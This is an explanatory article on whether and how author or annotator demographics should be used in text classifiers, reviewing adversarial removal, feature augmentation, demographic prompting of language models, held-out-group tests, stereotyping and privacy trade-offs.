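In every case, the original adversary had ended at around 50%, as if the trait had disappeared, but the new attacker, which had the same design, still did better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that an adversary's failure during training isn't enough evidence that the information is gone.

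Using five adversaries instead of one helped somewhat, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task and 54.1% for gender. With ten, the model could no longer learn its main task. Rare words may be part of the problem. Tweets on which the attackers consistently agreed tended to contain rarer words, which may appear too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to remove the information they carry about the author.

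Whether this matters depends on the goal. Elazar and Goldberg prove that if the encoder's output retains nothing about the group and the data are balanced, the classifier must have equal error rates in both groups. The reverse isn't true. An encoder could store the author's gender in one number that the label classifier ignores. An attacker would then recover gender perfectly, but the error rates on men's and women's posts could still be equal.

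The attacker's accuracy indicates how unequal a classifier's output could be. If the two groups are the same size and the best possible attacker has an accuracy of a, the shares of posts that a classifier flags in the two groups can differ by at most 2a − 1. An accuracy of 58.5% gives a limit of 17 percentage points. The actual difference may be zero, and a better attacker might show that the limit is higher. Comparing the groups' error rates is therefore a better test of equal treatment than trying to recover the group.

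Hiding the group completely can limit accuracy. Suppose 10% of posts by one group and 1% of posts by an equally large group are hateful. A perfect detector's flags would carry information about the author's group, because ten of every eleven flagged posts would come from the first group. An encoder that removed all information about the group therefore couldn't support a perfect detector.

If the aim is privacy, however, the information remaining in the encoder's output matters even when the errors are equal, because anyone with access to that output could use it to guess authors' traits.

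### Using the group to classify each new post

The correct label for some posts, such as "What a tramp!", depends on the author. Feature augmentation can account for this if it keeps the group copies of features when classifying new posts. In the earlier example, "weakness" would then add 1 to the score of a woman's post and subtract 1 from a man's.

In *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013) drew on differences in how men and women use words. Dirk Hovy (2015) tested classifiers on Trustpilot reviews for three tasks in five languages, and they consistently did better with information about the reviewers' age and gender. Lynn and colleagues (2017) applied feature augmentation to gender, age and personality, using these traits both in training and when applying the model to new posts.

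Huang and Paul object that Lynn's team inferred the traits from the users' own writing, which is the same kind of information the classifier uses. An improvement might therefore come from what the additional text reveals about a person rather than from gender or age itself.

Wrong group assignments also cause more errors when the classifier uses them for every post. In the earlier example of a word that men and women used differently, separate rules gave errors of 30% for men and 20% for women. If software assigns 88% of each gender correctly, the errors rise to about 35% and 27%. This is still much fairer than the single rule learned from mostly male posts, which had an error of 80% on women's uses. However, the single rule would give fewer errors for men.

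The early gains came from models that gave each word a fixed representation, whereas modern language models already adjust for context. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher, Hovy and colleagues (2022) tested whether information about gender and age still helps these newer models. They gave pretrained language models further training on text by people of known gender or age, in some cases while also training the model to predict the writer's group. A multilingual model adapted this way did considerably better, apparently confirming the earlier findings.

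But further training on reviews also teaches a model what reviews are like and improves its command of the language. Hung and colleagues controlled for these effects and found that the gains didn't come from demographic knowledge. They call adapting language models to demographic groups an unsolved problem. Their result doesn't rule out the older gains, which came from different models, but it does mean that a higher score after adaptation isn't enough evidence that a model has learned how men and women write. The comparison has to include a model with the same amount of further training on the same kind of text, but without the group information.

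### Describing people to a language model

With a general language model, the prompt can state the group. Recent studies of this approach mostly describe the annotator, not the author. For instance, researchers ask the model how a Black woman would label a post, not how to interpret a post that a Black woman wrote. These studies are relevant to disagreements over labels, but only indirectly to transfer between groups of authors. The emotion study by Li and colleagues did describe the authors, but the information barely helped.

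*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) included the shuffling test that NUFA lacks. In the setting most favourable to demographic information, annotators had mostly agreed on the training comments but often disagreed on the test comments. A text-only classifier had an AUC of 64.7%. Adding the annotators' real demographics raised it to 66.0%, while adding demographics shuffled among the annotators gave 64.5%. The small gain therefore came from real links between the annotators and their labels. In an easier setting, real demographics made no difference.

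Adding demographics to the prompt without further training often made predictions worse. On one collection of offensive comments, it lowered the AUC of three language models by 2 to 8 points. Fine-tuning worked better, raising a small model's AUC on the same comments from 61.4% to 69.0%. However, the same annotators had labelled both the training and test comments, so a detailed profile could identify an annotator and let the model learn that person's habits. On a hate speech collection where the test annotators were new, the same model gained only 0.6 points.

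Cai and Zafarani got more reliable results by letting demographics change a prediction mainly when the text alone left the model unsure:

final score = score from the text + gate × demographic adjustment

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's uncertainty. With the language model BERTweet, the adjustment raised AUC by 4.2 points on the offensive comments and 0.3 on the hate speech. It helped most with comments that annotators disagreed about, and could make results worse where they all agreed. The same design could use the author's group, but Cai and Zafarani didn't test that.

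### A test on held-out groups

In Cai and Zafarani's experiments, gains tended to be larger when more of the test annotators' combinations of traits also appeared in training, but the correlation was weak (0.16 with three labels and 0.08 with two). Wang and colleagues tested unseen groups more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict individual D3CODE labels from the text and the annotator's profile, leaving one group for each trait out of the training data, including people from Brazil, people from Oceania and people aged 50 or over. They then scored the model separately on seen and unseen groups.

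| Measure | Seen groups | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on individual labels | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Squared error on a group's average label | 0.255 | 0.310 |
| Correlation with the average over all annotators in the set | 0.482 | 0.368 |

The model predicted individual labels equally well for seen and unseen groups, but estimated average opinion less accurately for the unseen ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method can generalise to new groups, with that limitation.

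That conclusion is a little too favorable. F1 on individual labels was low for everyone, and most of the variation between individuals is unrelated to demographics, so this measure would hardly detect a failure on a new group. The drop in the other two measures can't be attributed to transfer alone, because the seen and unseen groups contain different people. Averages over fewer annotators are also noisier and so harder to predict. The test covers only one model and one dataset, and like the other studies it concerns annotators rather than authors.

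### Stereotypes and privacy

A language model given a description of a person may respond with a stereotype instead of knowledge of the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They compared the models' offensiveness ratings with those of real annotators, on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive).

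Women's offensiveness ratings were on average only 0.003 above the overall mean, but telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the mean, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. With this profile, the predicted ratings matched those of Black annotators less closely than with no profile. The match worsened by the equivalent of moving about 30% of the model's probability one step in the wrong direction on the five-point rating scale. For women and Asian annotators, it worsened by about half as much.

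By contrast, a profile brought models without this instruction training closer to every gender and racial group, averaged over offensiveness, politeness and intimacy ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction training introduces the stereotypes. Larger models didn't respond to profiles any more accurately than smaller ones.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning makes stereotypes easier to notice but doesn't prevent them. Wang and colleagues' prompt forbids inferring an opinion from an identity and gives "as a woman, she would..." as an example of what to avoid, but they report that one of their trained models still suggested women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offensive content.

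Leaving the author's group out of a model's input doesn't guarantee equal results. General language models used zero-shot made more errors on men's TalkLife posts, even though they weren't given the author's gender. But a moderation system that does use gender may delete a man's post and keep an identical one by a woman. This may be right when the meaning depends on the author, as with some slurs, but an individual can use a word differently from most people in their group.

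The methods also differ in how much they intrude on people's privacy. NUFA and the general version of feature augmentation need traits only for the training authors. Huang and Paul deleted the profile photos after inferring gender and age from them. A system that uses the author's group for every prediction has to collect or infer it for every user. Cai and Zafarani argue that such systems should operate only with informed consent and strong privacy protections. Some people will refuse, and a system that uses feature augmentation can classify their posts with the general copy alone.
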